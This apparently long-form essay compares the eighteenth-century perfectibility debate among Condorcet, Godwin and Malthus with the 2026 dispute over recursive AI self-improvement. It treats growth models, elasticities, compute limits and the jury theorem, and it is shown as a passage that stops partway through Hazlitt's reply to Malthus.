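# The Enlightenment debate on human perfectibility and the limits of AI self-improvement

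## The two debates and the terms they use

In the perfectibility debate, European writers of the late eighteenth century disputed whether human improvement has a limit. Perfectibility meant the capacity to go on improving, not the attainment of a perfect state. In the 1790s the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet and the English political philosopher William Godwin argued that nobody could name a point at which improvement must stop. Thomas Malthus replied in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population growth would always strain the food supply and cancel the gains.

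There is now a similar dispute about artificial intelligence. AI systems help to build their successors, and researchers disagree about whether this will make progress speed up by itself or whether some shortage will hold it back. The most likely shortage is of compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Compute has roughly the same role in this dispute as food had in the 1798 one, as the resource that might limit progress.

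### 1750 to 1798

In 1750 Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, then a student at the Sorbonne and later France's finance minister, argued in a lecture there that knowledge accumulates through history. He said each generation inherits what earlier ones learned, so humanity as a whole advances even while particular nations rise and fall.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau supplied the word five years later in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), where he used *perfectibilité* for a faculty that separates people from other animals. He thought instinct fixes what an animal does, while people can resist it, learn by watching others and pick up new habits. He also blamed this faculty for much of human misery.

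Robert Wallace, a Scottish minister, raised the population objection against his own utopia. In *Various Prospects of Mankind, Nature, and Providence* (1761), he described a society of equals with common property, then conceded that it would thrive until it had more people than the earth could feed. He thought this fatal to his scheme, though he expected it to happen far in the future, when people had cultivated the whole planet like a garden.

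Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* appeared in 1793, while the French Revolution was turning violent. Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* around the same time, while hiding from the revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest. He died in custody in 1794, and the book came out the next year. Malthus found it remarkable that Condorcet kept his faith in progress while one of the most enlightened nations in the world was hunting him.

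Malthus published his own essay anonymously in 1798. The objection about population was by then almost forty years old, and Condorcet had raised it himself but judged the danger very distant. Malthus instead held that the pressure of population on food was "imminent and immediate", had operated throughout recorded history, and would continue however much the harvest grew.

### 1965 to 2026

The AI debate usually starts from a few sentences by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be what Good called an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence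 far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Tom Cunningham puts this passage first in a dated list in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came decades later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the American writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it from 2001 onward, and think it plausible that he coined it. Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a program that understands its own workings and rewrites them. AI companies in 2026 describe a rather different process, in which models write code, run experiments and debug training runs to produce the next model, while people mostly choose what to try. In this process, a whole research operation improves, made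 up of staff and chips as well as models.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) strictly, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company added. The phrase then "erupted on social media", according to the article *RSI Is the New AGI*, and other companies soon used it in their own ways. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treated RSI as a matter of degree, ranging from "progress toward RSI" to "full RSI", and noted that people still set the company's research priorities. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* of a strong expectation that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI, which places it in the future. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called RSI a major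 factor behind gains his laboratory had already made, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Within six months, companies described recursive self-improvement as absent, partly present and already producing benefits. They may agree on the facts but use the term differently. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models, others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and Anthropic only to full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more and more productive. The loosest sense, that AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable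 AI systems, is the safest to adopt because it is plainly true today and carries no hidden assumptions.

### Four claims that people run together

Most of the interesting disagreement concerns what follows from that loose sense. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term and define four narrower ideas:

1. **Feedback loop.** What a system puts out today becomes an input to it tomorrow.
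2. **Automatability of AI research.** AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost.
3. **Self-sustaining acceleration.** AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.
4. **Intelligence explosion.** AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

The existence of a feedback loop proves very little, because nearly every technology contributes in some way to its own improvement. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example, and AI has long had loops of this kind.

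Automatability is a much stronger claim, but it is still only about what machines could do. A company might keep its human researchers even if machines could do their work, because new methods spread slowly or because a regulator requires it.

Good moved too quickly from automatability to acceleration. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and need one year to double its algorithmic efficiency. (Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling it halves the compute needed.) Suppose also that each doubling doubles the amount of research the laboratory can do, but that the next doubling takes three times as much research to find. The second doubling then takes a year and a half, and the third takes two years and three months. Progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

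Now suppose each doubling needs only one and a half times as much research as the last. The second takes nine months, the third a little under seven, and the intervals keep shrinking. Progress accelerates when research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the research. This is why Cunningham and colleagues say that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an essential input. Even without full automation, a laboratory's progress could accelerate if the feedback through its AI systems is strong enough.

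The last gap is between acceleration and explosion. In the example with shrinking intervals, infinitely many doublings occur within four years, which no physical machine will achieve. The model's assumptions must therefore fail before the four years are up, but the model does not show at what point.

Large investments depend on these distinctions. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar building programme as a bet on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI, and admitted that today's revenue cannot justify the programme. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving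 AI. Since a feedback loop already exists, the bet only makes sense if it is about how strong the loop is or will become.

### Three kinds of growth

People often use "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast", which hides the difference that matters here. The table shows four quantities over six periods, each starting at 1.

| Period | Linear: add 1 | Exponential: double | Faster than exponential, always finite | Faster than exponential, infinite at period 6 |
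|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so its percentage growth rate falls (100%, then 50%, then 33%). Exponential growth keeps the percentage constant. In the other two columns, the percentage rises. One multiplies by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on. The other follows the formula 6 ÷ (6 − period). It is lower than every other column through period 4, equals the linear column at period 5, and has no finite value at period 6.

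Cunningham and colleagues express the difference in a single number, an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Hold all outside inputs fixed and raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Then ask by what percentage the amount of new improvement per month goes up, counting every route by which better algorithms help or hinder the search for more of them. In symbols, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* for the amount by which it improves per unit of time, the number is

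d log *Ȧ* / d log *A*.

When the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Growth is exponential only when the elasticity is exactly 1. Above 1, growth accelerates, and the acceleration sustains itself. The linear column has an elasticity of 0 and the exponential column an elasticity of 1.

The process in the infinite column has a constant elasticity of 2, and any process whose elasticity stays fixed above 1 reaches infinity at a definite date. A process that accelerates forever but stays finite, like the one in the middle column, needs an elasticity that falls toward 1 without reaching it. Cunningham cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2019 distinguished a "Type I" explosion, where growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, from a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. Real elasticities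 also change. An elasticity above 1 this year may drop below 1 later, when the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

The table also shows how the theses in the two debates differ. Every column, even the linear one, eventually passes any given number, so Condorcet's thesis that improvement has no assignable limit could be true of a world that improves very slowly. The thesis about AI concerns speed, and it could be true of a process that accelerates for five years and then stops. An argument that some limit exists is therefore a much stronger objection to Condorcet than to people who expect AI to accelerate, since they need only that the limit be far enough away. Malthus's argument is awkward for both because the obstacle it describes is already present. Population tends to grow like the exponential column, and food at best like the linear one.

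### What a historical comparison can show

If people can't use early data to tell the columns apart reliably, they will fall back on their sense of how technology usually develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They think the camps disagree mostly about the history and future of technological change, and less about the machines. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one should make predictions, and what path technology follows in the long run.

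Their best example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he holds that a new one always takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Because this is a theory of history, a slowdown in any particular kind of chip would not count against it. Fisher and Severini also separate a "strong" version of the transformationalist view, which says the outcome is inevitable, from a "weak" one, which says it is likely. The strong version resembles the belief in the "necessary and inevitable progress of the human mind" that Malthus attributed to Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

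This thesis has a good deal of support. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop in July 2025, records that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see the same practice as a mundane extension of existing software tools. But the thesis fits the narrower dispute about self-improvement less well. Fisher and Severini themselves class questions about resources and computational plateaus as technical, and a shortage of compute is such a question. Companies could also help to measure the elasticity. The measurements are poor so far, and METR calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship of all. For now, people rely on their views of history in place of good measurements, but better data could reduce that reliance.

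As a track record, history offers hardly any evidence about whether AI will accelerate. Anyone who expects it to can cite Malthus, who predicted scarcity and underestimated human invention. A sceptic can cite Henry Adams, the American historian, who took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a law of acceleration, extended the law to thought itself, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. A single debate is too small a sample to generalise from, and a longer list of examples would mostly reflect who drew it up.

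The reason an old objection succeeded or failed can still inform the debate about AI. If food did not limit improvement because farmers found ways to get more from each acre, the question for AI is whether laboratories can get more from each chip, and for how long. If the decisive change was instead that couples chose to have fewer children, the right counterpart is how fast companies and governments decide to build, rather than any fact about chips. If both causes were at work, each needs its own test against the AI evidence, because one may apply to AI even if the other does not.

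## The case for improvement without assignable limit: Condorcet and Godwin

Condorcet divided the history of the human mind into ten epochs. The first nine cover the past, and the tenth, available in a 1796 English translation as *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, is a forecast. In it he hoped for equality between nations, more equality within them, and "the real improvement of man". His argument about limits concerns the last of these hopes. He first works out how far better teaching, better methods and more schooling could take people with the brains they already have. He then considers whether their brains might improve too.

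### Science and instruction

Condorcet thought that progress in science improves teaching, and that better teaching then speeds up science. In the terms now used for AI, this is a feedback loop, because each generation's discoveries become part of the next generation's training. He gave the example of mathematics, where a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more of the principles than Newton had learned by study or discovered by genius.

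The loop only works if teachers can compress what they teach. Suppose a student takes ten years to reach the edge of a subject, and each generation of research doubles what there is to learn. If teaching stays the same, the next generation's students need twenty years, and students two generations after that need eighty. But if each generation's textbooks fit twice as much into the same hours, students still take ten years and have a career left for new work. Condorcet believed compression would keep up. As each science advances, he wrote, people get better at fitting the proofs of many truths into a small space, so equally talented students will always catch up with current knowledge at the same age. He ranked this loop among the most powerful causes of human improvement, and thought its action was "incessantly increased".

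### Whether the mind fills up

Condorcet himself raised the obvious worry that compression might eventually fail. Nobody supposes, he observed, that human beings could exhaust the facts of nature, and even the relations between quantities form a system too large for any mind to grasp whole. The danger is that a mind can hold only so much, and what people already know might one day take up all their powers, leaving none for discovering more.

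He replied that as facts pile up, people sort them into classes and bring the classes under more general facts. (Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, covers falling stones, tides and the orbits of planets in a one-line formula.) He added that instruments and methods of recording become more exact, and that notation becomes simpler, so people can take in more with the same intelligence and attention. Ordinary students can eventually follow discoveries that once only the most determined minds could. He proposed two tools to speed this up: tables that show at a glance how a large number of objects are connected, and a universal language of signs, which people would learn along with each science, as they learn algebra.

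He also drew a contrast with mechanics. A lever that multiplies force gives up speed, but he believed that better methods of thought increase "both the force and the rapidity" of the mind's work.

The weakest step in Condorcet's argument is his claim that new methods will arrive when they are needed. If existing methods became inadequate, he wrote, simpler and more general ones "would soon come to their aid", because the progress that creates the need also supplies the means. This does sometimes happen. Astronomers of the early seventeenth century were struggling with endless multiplication when John Napier published logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. But needing a new method doesn't guarantee that one will be found, and Condorcet gave no reason why the next should come soon, or why finding it should take no more work than finding the last. His evidence was that new methods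 had kept appearing, which gives his claim some support but can't settle whether each one takes more work to find.

### A larger supply of talent

Condorcet estimated that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty of the people born with talent got the instruction needed to develop it. He thought general schooling would greatly increase the number of people advancing the sciences. Botany, mineralogy and meteorology would gain most, since they depend on many observations over a wide territory. But even in sciences that advance by solitary thought, people of modest ability could contribute small improvements that the great inventors had passed over.

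The figure was a guess. If it was right, schooling every talented person would multiply the supply of trained minds by fifty, an enormous but finite gain of between five and six doublings. After that, the number of researchers could grow only as fast as the population, unless the sciences began to draw on people with less aptitude.

### The same minds with better methods

Condorcet meant all of this to hold for human beings as they are. "The energy, the real extent of the human intellect may remain the same," he wrote, while its instruments multiply and its language gains in precision. On that basis alone he concluded that "the perfectibility of man is indefinite". He then argued that there would be even more reason for hope if the natural faculties themselves could improve, through longer and healthier lives and through inheritance, as in the breeding of domestic animals. He offered the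 inheritance of mental gifts as a conjecture, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

People who study AI progress make much the same distinction between better algorithms, which a company can run on the chips it already has, and better chips. In Condorcet's argument, the brain, with its fixed powers, corresponds to the chips, and methods, notation and textbooks correspond to the algorithms. His main claim therefore resembles the idea behind a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive progress on a fixed stock of chips. But his claim only requires improvement to continue, while a software intelligence explosion requires it to speed up.

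The comparison is weak in two ways. Extra chips of the same kind are more like extra educated people than better brains, since a company uses them to run more copies of a model or more experiments at once. And human learning disappears at death, so every generation has to teach the next from the beginning. Each round of Condorcet's loop therefore takes about as long as a childhood. A company can copy an improved model almost immediately, so its loop can run much faster, but the speed doesn't determine whether each round will yield more or less than the one before.

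### Two meanings of "indefinite"

Condorcet gave the word "indefinite" two meanings, which he explained using the average length of life because it can be measured in numbers.

In the weaker sense, a quantity keeps growing forever but never passes some bound *L*. His wording is untidy (the translation has growth approaching "an illimitable extent"), but he goes on to describe a term that life "may for ever approach, but can never surpass". An example is

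*x*(*t*) = 100 − 50/2^*t*,

which starts at 50 and closes half of the remaining gap to 100 in every period.

In the strict sense, there is no such bound. Whatever number *M* anyone names as the limit, a time comes when *x*(*t*) is greater than *M*. An example is

*x*(*t*) = 50 + 10 log₂(1 + *t*),

which also starts at 50 and gains another 10 each time 1 + *t* doubles.

| Period *t* | Growth toward a bound of 100 | Growth past any bound |
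|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 70 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 80 |
| 15 | 99.998 | 90 |
| 31 | just under 100 | 100 |
| 63 | just under 100 | 110 |

Neither sense requires acceleration. Improvement slows from the start in both columns. In the bounded one, each period's gain is half the last, and in the unbounded one, each further 10 takes twice as long as the 10 before it. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, requires an elasticity above 1, and the elasticity in both columns is negative. Condorcet sometimes wrote as though progress would speed up, as in his remark about force and rapidity, but his thesis that improvement is indefinite doesn't depend on that.

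The bounded column is also ahead for the first thirty periods, so someone living in period 7 would be more impressed by the bounded process, even though it has almost finished.

Condorcet wrote that people could not tell where the bound on the length of life lay, or even whether the laws of nature had set one, and he thought them equally ignorant about perfectibility in general. This is much more modest than his announcement, near the start of the chapter, that "nature has fixed no limits to our hopes". The modest claim, that nobody can point to the limit, is very hard to refute, since an opponent would have to name a level of improvement and show that people could never get past it. It is also not much use for planning, because it would be true whether the limit was a thousand years off or just ahead.

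### Population

Condorcet did consider one possible limit, and in doing so he anticipated nearly all of Malthus's objection. He expected farmers to get more from less land with less work, and he saw that each generation would then be larger than the last. Eventually there might be more people than could be fed. Happiness and population would then decline together, or there would be "a sort of oscillation between good and evil", with misery returning at intervals. Human perfectibility would have reached a point it could never pass.

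Condorcet thought the danger was too remote for anyone in the 1790s to judge usefully. He expected that by the time it arose, people would have knowledge his contemporaries could hardly imagine. He wondered how far they might have taken the art of converting the elements into substances fit for human use, an advance that would presumably make farmland matter less.

Condorcet argued that even if population did reach the limit of the food supply, this would threaten neither happiness nor perfectibility. By then reason would have advanced alongside science, and superstition would have lost its hold on morals. People would understand that they owe future generations happiness, rather than mere existence, and would give up "the puerile idea of encumbering the earth with useless and wretched mortals". They would choose to have fewer children, so population would stop growing at the level the food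 supply allowed, without early deaths to limit it.

This is a cleverer answer than the appeal to distance, because food would limit only the number of people, while their knowledge, health and conduct went on improving. But reason needs time to change people's habits, and it has centuries only if food runs short in the remote future. If food is already short, as Malthus would claim, people need this prudence at once, and Condorcet expected it only after a long education.

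The answer also has a drawback that he did not mention. Once every talented person has schooling and the population stops growing, the supply of researchers stops growing too, and all further progress has to come from better methods.

### The jury theorem and the claim to a first model

In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, the political scientist Mahendra Prasad (2019) claims that Condorcet was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, 180 years before Good. Prasad finds the model in Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions, particularly in the result now called the jury theorem.

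Take a statement that is either true or false, and an odd number *n* of voters. Each voter has the same probability *p* of judging the statement correctly, and *p* is greater than one half. Everyone votes honestly, and the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's any likelier. A majority of the group is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. To get that chance, add up

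[*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* greater than *n*/2. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. At 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

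Prasad uses the theorem to explain much of Condorcet's politics. Schooling for everyone raises *p*, and votes for everyone, whatever their sex, race or class, raise *n*. Condorcet preferred voting by post to large meetings, where factions might form and people would stop thinking for themselves. Prasad combines these ideas into a "virtuous cycle" in which better collective judgement leads to better instruction, which raises *p* again, and to better technology and health, which raise *n*.

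By the definitions set out earlier, the theorem describes neither an explosion nor an acceleration. A probability cannot exceed 1. In the example, going from 11 voters to 101 adds about 23 percentage points, and the next 900 voters add only the remaining two or so. Prasad uses a looser standard in an earlier paper, *Back to the Future* (2017), requiring only that a large number of beliefs become much more likely to be true in a fairly short time. And a society that was nearly certain about today's questions could move on to others, since there is no fixed supply of questions. That is a fair defence of Condorcet's general outlook. But an intelligence explosion is a claim about speed, and the theorem does not address how fast people settle new questions.

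The feedback is missing from the theorem too, since the formula takes *p* and *n* as given. Prasad supplied it in the 2017 paper with a new model, in which a group of voters judges one statement after another and learns as it goes. Every voter's *p* rises by a factor *q* when the majority is right, falls by the same factor when it is wrong, and stays the same after a tie. Prasad kept the group's size fixed to answer Malthus, because knowledge can then grow without population growth. Prasad concludes that the expected value of *p* approaches 1 as voting continues.

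Learning in this model has to slow down, because *q* must stay below 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.9, a success can raise *p* by at most 11%, and at 0.99 by about 1%. The conclusion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, a condition Prasad leaves out. Suppose *p* starts at 0.6 and the majority is right every time, but the first success raises *p* by 5%, the next by 2.5%, the next by 1.25%, and so on. Prasad's stated conditions permit this, yet *p* never gets past about 0.66. A feedback loop can therefore run forever, succeed at every step, and still barely improve. How much each round raises *p* in practice has to be measured, and neither Condorcet nor Prasad did that.

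The assumption of independence is even more of a problem when the voters are machines. Prasad admits that independent and honest voting is "highly unlikely in the empirical world". Copies of a single AI model are a particularly bad case because they share the same training and so tend to get the same questions wrong. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time overall, with each copy having a 72.5% chance of answering correctly on four questions in five, but only a 10% chance on the remaining fifth, where its training is misleading. A poll of 101 copies will get nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so the majority will be right about 80% of the time, and polling a million copies would not improve on that.

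Condorcet has a stronger claim to be a forerunner because he described a feedback loop between science and instruction, although he never wrote an equation for it. The *Sketch* does not use the jury theorem. Prasad attributes this to the book's popular style and to the danger Condorcet was in when he wrote it, which may be right. Still, the link between the mathematics of 1785 and the forecast of the 1790s is mostly Prasad's own reconstruction.

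### Godwin's version

Godwin reached a similar conclusion from morals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he argued that moral and political improvement comes from a better understanding of moral and political truth, and that this understanding has no limit. He thought that people who see a truth clearly need no other motive to act on it. He treated a struggle between passion and reason as a contest between two opinions, which the mind can judge on their merits. If he was right, people's conduct improves whenever they understand moral and political truth better.

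Godwin blamed institutions for bad conduct. He calls oppression, servility and fraud "the immediate growth of the established administration of property" in a passage that Malthus quotes. Where people lived in plenty and shared alike, he expected that "the narrow principle of selfishness would vanish". Nobody would have to guard a small store of goods, people free of anxiety about food could turn to thought, and each person would help with the inquiries of all the others. Godwin therefore had a loop of his own, in which fairer arrangements free people to inquire, and the truths they find make them behave better and keep the arrangements fair.

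Godwin saw government as a large part of the problem because it kept people dependent and ignorant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, he held that independent private judgment produces truth, and through it virtue and happiness, so society must replace any institution that interferes with that judgment. His future society would do without organised cooperation of every kind, including marriage and orchestras. His ideal citizens would each judge alone, as the jury theorem assumes voters do. Condorcet looked to universal instruction to spread knowledge, while Godwin put more faith in removing the authorities that held it back.

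Godwin's boldest conjecture was that the mind would gradually gain control of the body's processes, until people could prolong life indefinitely. His evidence, as Malthus quotes it, came from everyday experience. He claimed that good news can drive off an illness, and that a man who walks twenty miles half-heartedly comes home exhausted, but if he walks them "full of ardour" he comes home as fresh as when he started. Malthus replied that the eager walker merely fails to notice that he is tired. If we keep doubling his motive and sending him another twenty miles, the length of his walk will "ultimately depend upon muscle and not mind". Malthus's argument is stronger, because Godwin's examples are of small effects and he needed a reason to expect effects that keep growing.

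Godwin had begun to retreat before Malthus published. He revised *Political Justice* in 1795 and again in 1797, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he gave feeling a much larger part in human motives and cut the more utopian passages. In 1800 he listed the book's main errors, including his failure to recognize that "feeling, and not judgment, is the source of human actions". He credited David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* with correcting him. This admission greatly weakens his theory, because if people can see the truth and still fail to act on it, knowledge may keep growing while conduct stays the same. Godwin could still defend progress, as the encyclopedia suggests, by relying more on the removal of bad institutions and less on the power of truth, but this is a weaker argument than his original one.

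Godwin kept the main doctrine. Answering his critics in 1801, he wrote that he now preferred to speak of the "progressive nature of man" rather than of perfectibility, but that he meant the same thing by it. He still thought that vice thrives on ignorance. He argued that people who cheat their neighbours believe they are serving themselves, and that with more knowledge they would find that many interests they had thought opposed are the same.

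Godwin also knew about the population objection and gave it its own chapter in *Political Justice*. He replied, in words Malthus quotes, that raising it meant foreseeing "difficulties at a great distance". He argued that three quarters of the habitable globe lay uncultivated and that farmers could improve the rest immeasurably, so "myriads of centuries of still increasing population" might pass before the earth ran short. A myriad is ten thousand, so this means millions of years. New land would provide almost none of that time. Cultivating the other three quarters at the same yield would quadruple the harvest, enough for two doublings of population, and any further growth would require larger and larger crops on each acre.

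Godwin had also noticed that some principle in human society keeps population down to the level of the food available. Malthus, who thought this principle was misery and the fear of misery, complained that Godwin had treated it as a mystery and never tried to find out what it was.

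## Malthus's case that population cancels improvement

According to the editor's note in *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions* (1894), Malthus wrote the *Essay* after discussing Godwin's opinions with his father, who had been Rousseau's executor. Malthus was a 32-year-old clergyman who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and he laid out his main argument almost as a proof. He promised to retract it gladly if anyone could remove the difficulty, "even in theory".

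### The argument step by step

Malthus began with two postulates, which are the first two premises below. The other steps come from the chapters that follow.

1. People need food to live.
2. Sexual passion is necessary and will stay nearly as strong as it is now.
3. If nothing holds it back, population therefore doubles about every 25 years.
4. Food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years.
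5. There can't be more people than the food supports, so something must always hold population down.
6. Everything that can hold it down is a form of misery or vice.

Malthus concluded that a large part of mankind will always suffer, and that no society can exist in which everybody lives in comfort and leisure, without worrying about feeding a family. The last two premises show only that some misery or vice will always exist. His claim that there will be a great deal depends on the size of the gap between the third and fourth premises.

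Malthus aimed his second postulate at Godwin, who had conjectured that sexual passion might one day die out. Malthus replied that the best argument for perfectibility is the progress people have already made, and that they had made none toward losing sexual passion in four thousand years. He said that a writer who claims men will turn into ostriches should first show that their necks are getting longer.

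His evidence for the third premise came from North America. New England had 21,200 settlers in 1643 and half a million people by 1760, although he believed more people had left than arrived in the meantime. The population had therefore doubled every 25 or 26 years. In the frontier settlements it doubled in 15 years, so he thought 25 was a cautious choice.

Malthus had much less evidence for the fourth premise. He supposed that with the best possible policy Britain might double its harvest in 25 years, and then add the same amount in each later 25-year period. He offered this as a concession to his opponents, and thought it "certainly far beyond the truth".

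### From 1 and 1 to 512 and 10

Malthus then applied the two ratios to the whole earth, starting with a population that had just enough food. The last column shows the food divided by the population.

| Years | Population if unchecked | Food | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 75 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 125 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
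| 150 | 64 | 7 | 11% |
| 175 | 128 | 8 | 6% |
| 200 | 256 | 9 | 3.5% |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 2% |

For Britain, which he took to have seven million people, the same ratios give 112 million after a century, with food for 35 million.

Malthus knew that the other 77 million would never exist. In the table, food grows by 11% between years 200 and 225, so some restraint must hold population growth to 11% over a period in which the population could double.

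Malthus's argument doesn't depend on a limit to food production. He allowed that the harvest might increase forever and become "greater than any assignable quantity", which is what Condorcet meant by "indefinite" in the strict sense. His argument doesn't require the harvest to grow by fixed amounts, either. If the harvest doubled every 50 years, it would be about 23 times as large after 225 years, but an unchecked population would be 512 times as large, and each person would have 4% of the original ration. The argument requires only that food grow more slowly than people could multiply, so showing that the earth can always yield more doesn't refute it.

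### The two checks

Malthus used the term "preventive check" for anything that prevents births, chiefly marrying late or not at all. He found it in every rank of English society. A gentleman with a small income hesitates to marry because he and his wife would sink to the level of tradesmen. A farmer's son waits until he has a farm. A labourer on eighteen pence a day wonders how to divide it among four or five people. A household servant would have to give up good food and light work for "a miserable ale-house" if he married.

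The positive check is anything that cuts lives short, and it falls mostly on the poor. Malthus believed that far too many of the children who died each year came from families unable to feed or look after them properly. Those who survived were often stunted. He wrote that country boys who looked fourteen or fifteen were frequently eighteen or nineteen.

Famine and disease are clearly misery, but late marriage is harder to classify. Malthus argued that it leads "almost necessarily, though not absolutely" to vice, and that even the slightest reluctance to marry because of the expense is a kind of misery. By that standard, an engaged couple who wait three years until they can afford a cottage are miserable. Defining misery this broadly makes the sixth premise very nearly true by definition, but it also makes the conclusion much less frightening, because a country with no misery worse than long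 engagements would be far better off than the England of 1798.

### How wages return to where they started

The checks matter to Malthus's argument because they undo gains. He imagined a country with just enough food for seven million people to live on easily. The population grows to, say, eight million before the food supply increases, so people have on average an eighth less to eat. There are now more labourers than the work requires, so wages fall while food prices rise. Poor people put off marriage and struggle to raise the children they have, so the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more hands, plough new land and manure the old, until they grow enough for eight million. The country then has a million more people, but labourers are only about as comfortable as before, so they marry earlier again and the cycle repeats.

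The same thing happens if the harvest improves first. Suppose population stays level when each person has 100 units of food a year, and grows by 1% a year for every 10 units above that. A better plough raises the harvest by a fifth, so everyone has 120 units. Births rise or deaths fall, and population grows by 2% a year, then more slowly as rations shrink. It stops growing when there are a fifth more people, with 100 units each. To keep people at 110 units, farmers would have to increase the harvest by 1% every year.

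Malthus explained how Americans could multiply so fast and still live well by comparing empty fertile land to a large reservoir fed by a small stream. The more people draw off the water, the more they get each year, but the sooner they have only the stream. He called a new colony's condition "a bloom of youth that no efforts can arrest".

Malthus had little direct evidence of the cycle in Europe, which he blamed on historians writing only about the upper classes. He also pointed out that money wages can stay level while food prices rise, which hides a real fall in pay. He listed what a proper history would record, including the proportion of adults who married, child deaths among the poor and among the comfortable, and changes in real wages. The list was a fair way to make his theory testable, though he could not carry out the test himself.

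He was nevertheless confident enough to base policy on it. He argued that if the rich topped up every labourer's pay from eighteen pence a day to five shillings, the country would have no more meat than before, and buyers would bid its price up from sixpence or sevenpence a pound to two or three shillings. He wanted to abolish parish relief because he thought it made matters worse by encouraging poor people to marry with no prospect of supporting a family.

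### Why he thought the difficulty was already present

Malthus differed from Wallace, Condorcet and Godwin mainly over when the shortage would begin. He agreed that if it was as far off as they supposed, it was no reason to abandon a good scheme, since such a distant event "might fairly be left to providence".

Wallace compared the number of people with the most that the whole earth could ever feed, while Malthus compared how fast people could multiply with how fast farmers could increase the harvest. On Malthus's account, people can be short of food while most of the earth is still empty, because uncultivated land in America doesn't feed a labourer in Surrey next winter.

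The essayist William Hazlitt replied to Malthus in a series of letters published in 1807, which open the fourth volume of *The Collected Works of William Hazlitt* (1902). He thought Malthus had confused farming new land with getting more from land already farmed. Where there is spare land, he argued, twice as many people can farm twice the area and grow twice as much, so food keeps pace with population. Food production grows slowly only when people have to get more from the same land. In his view, until every country is full, any shortage must come from human arrangements.

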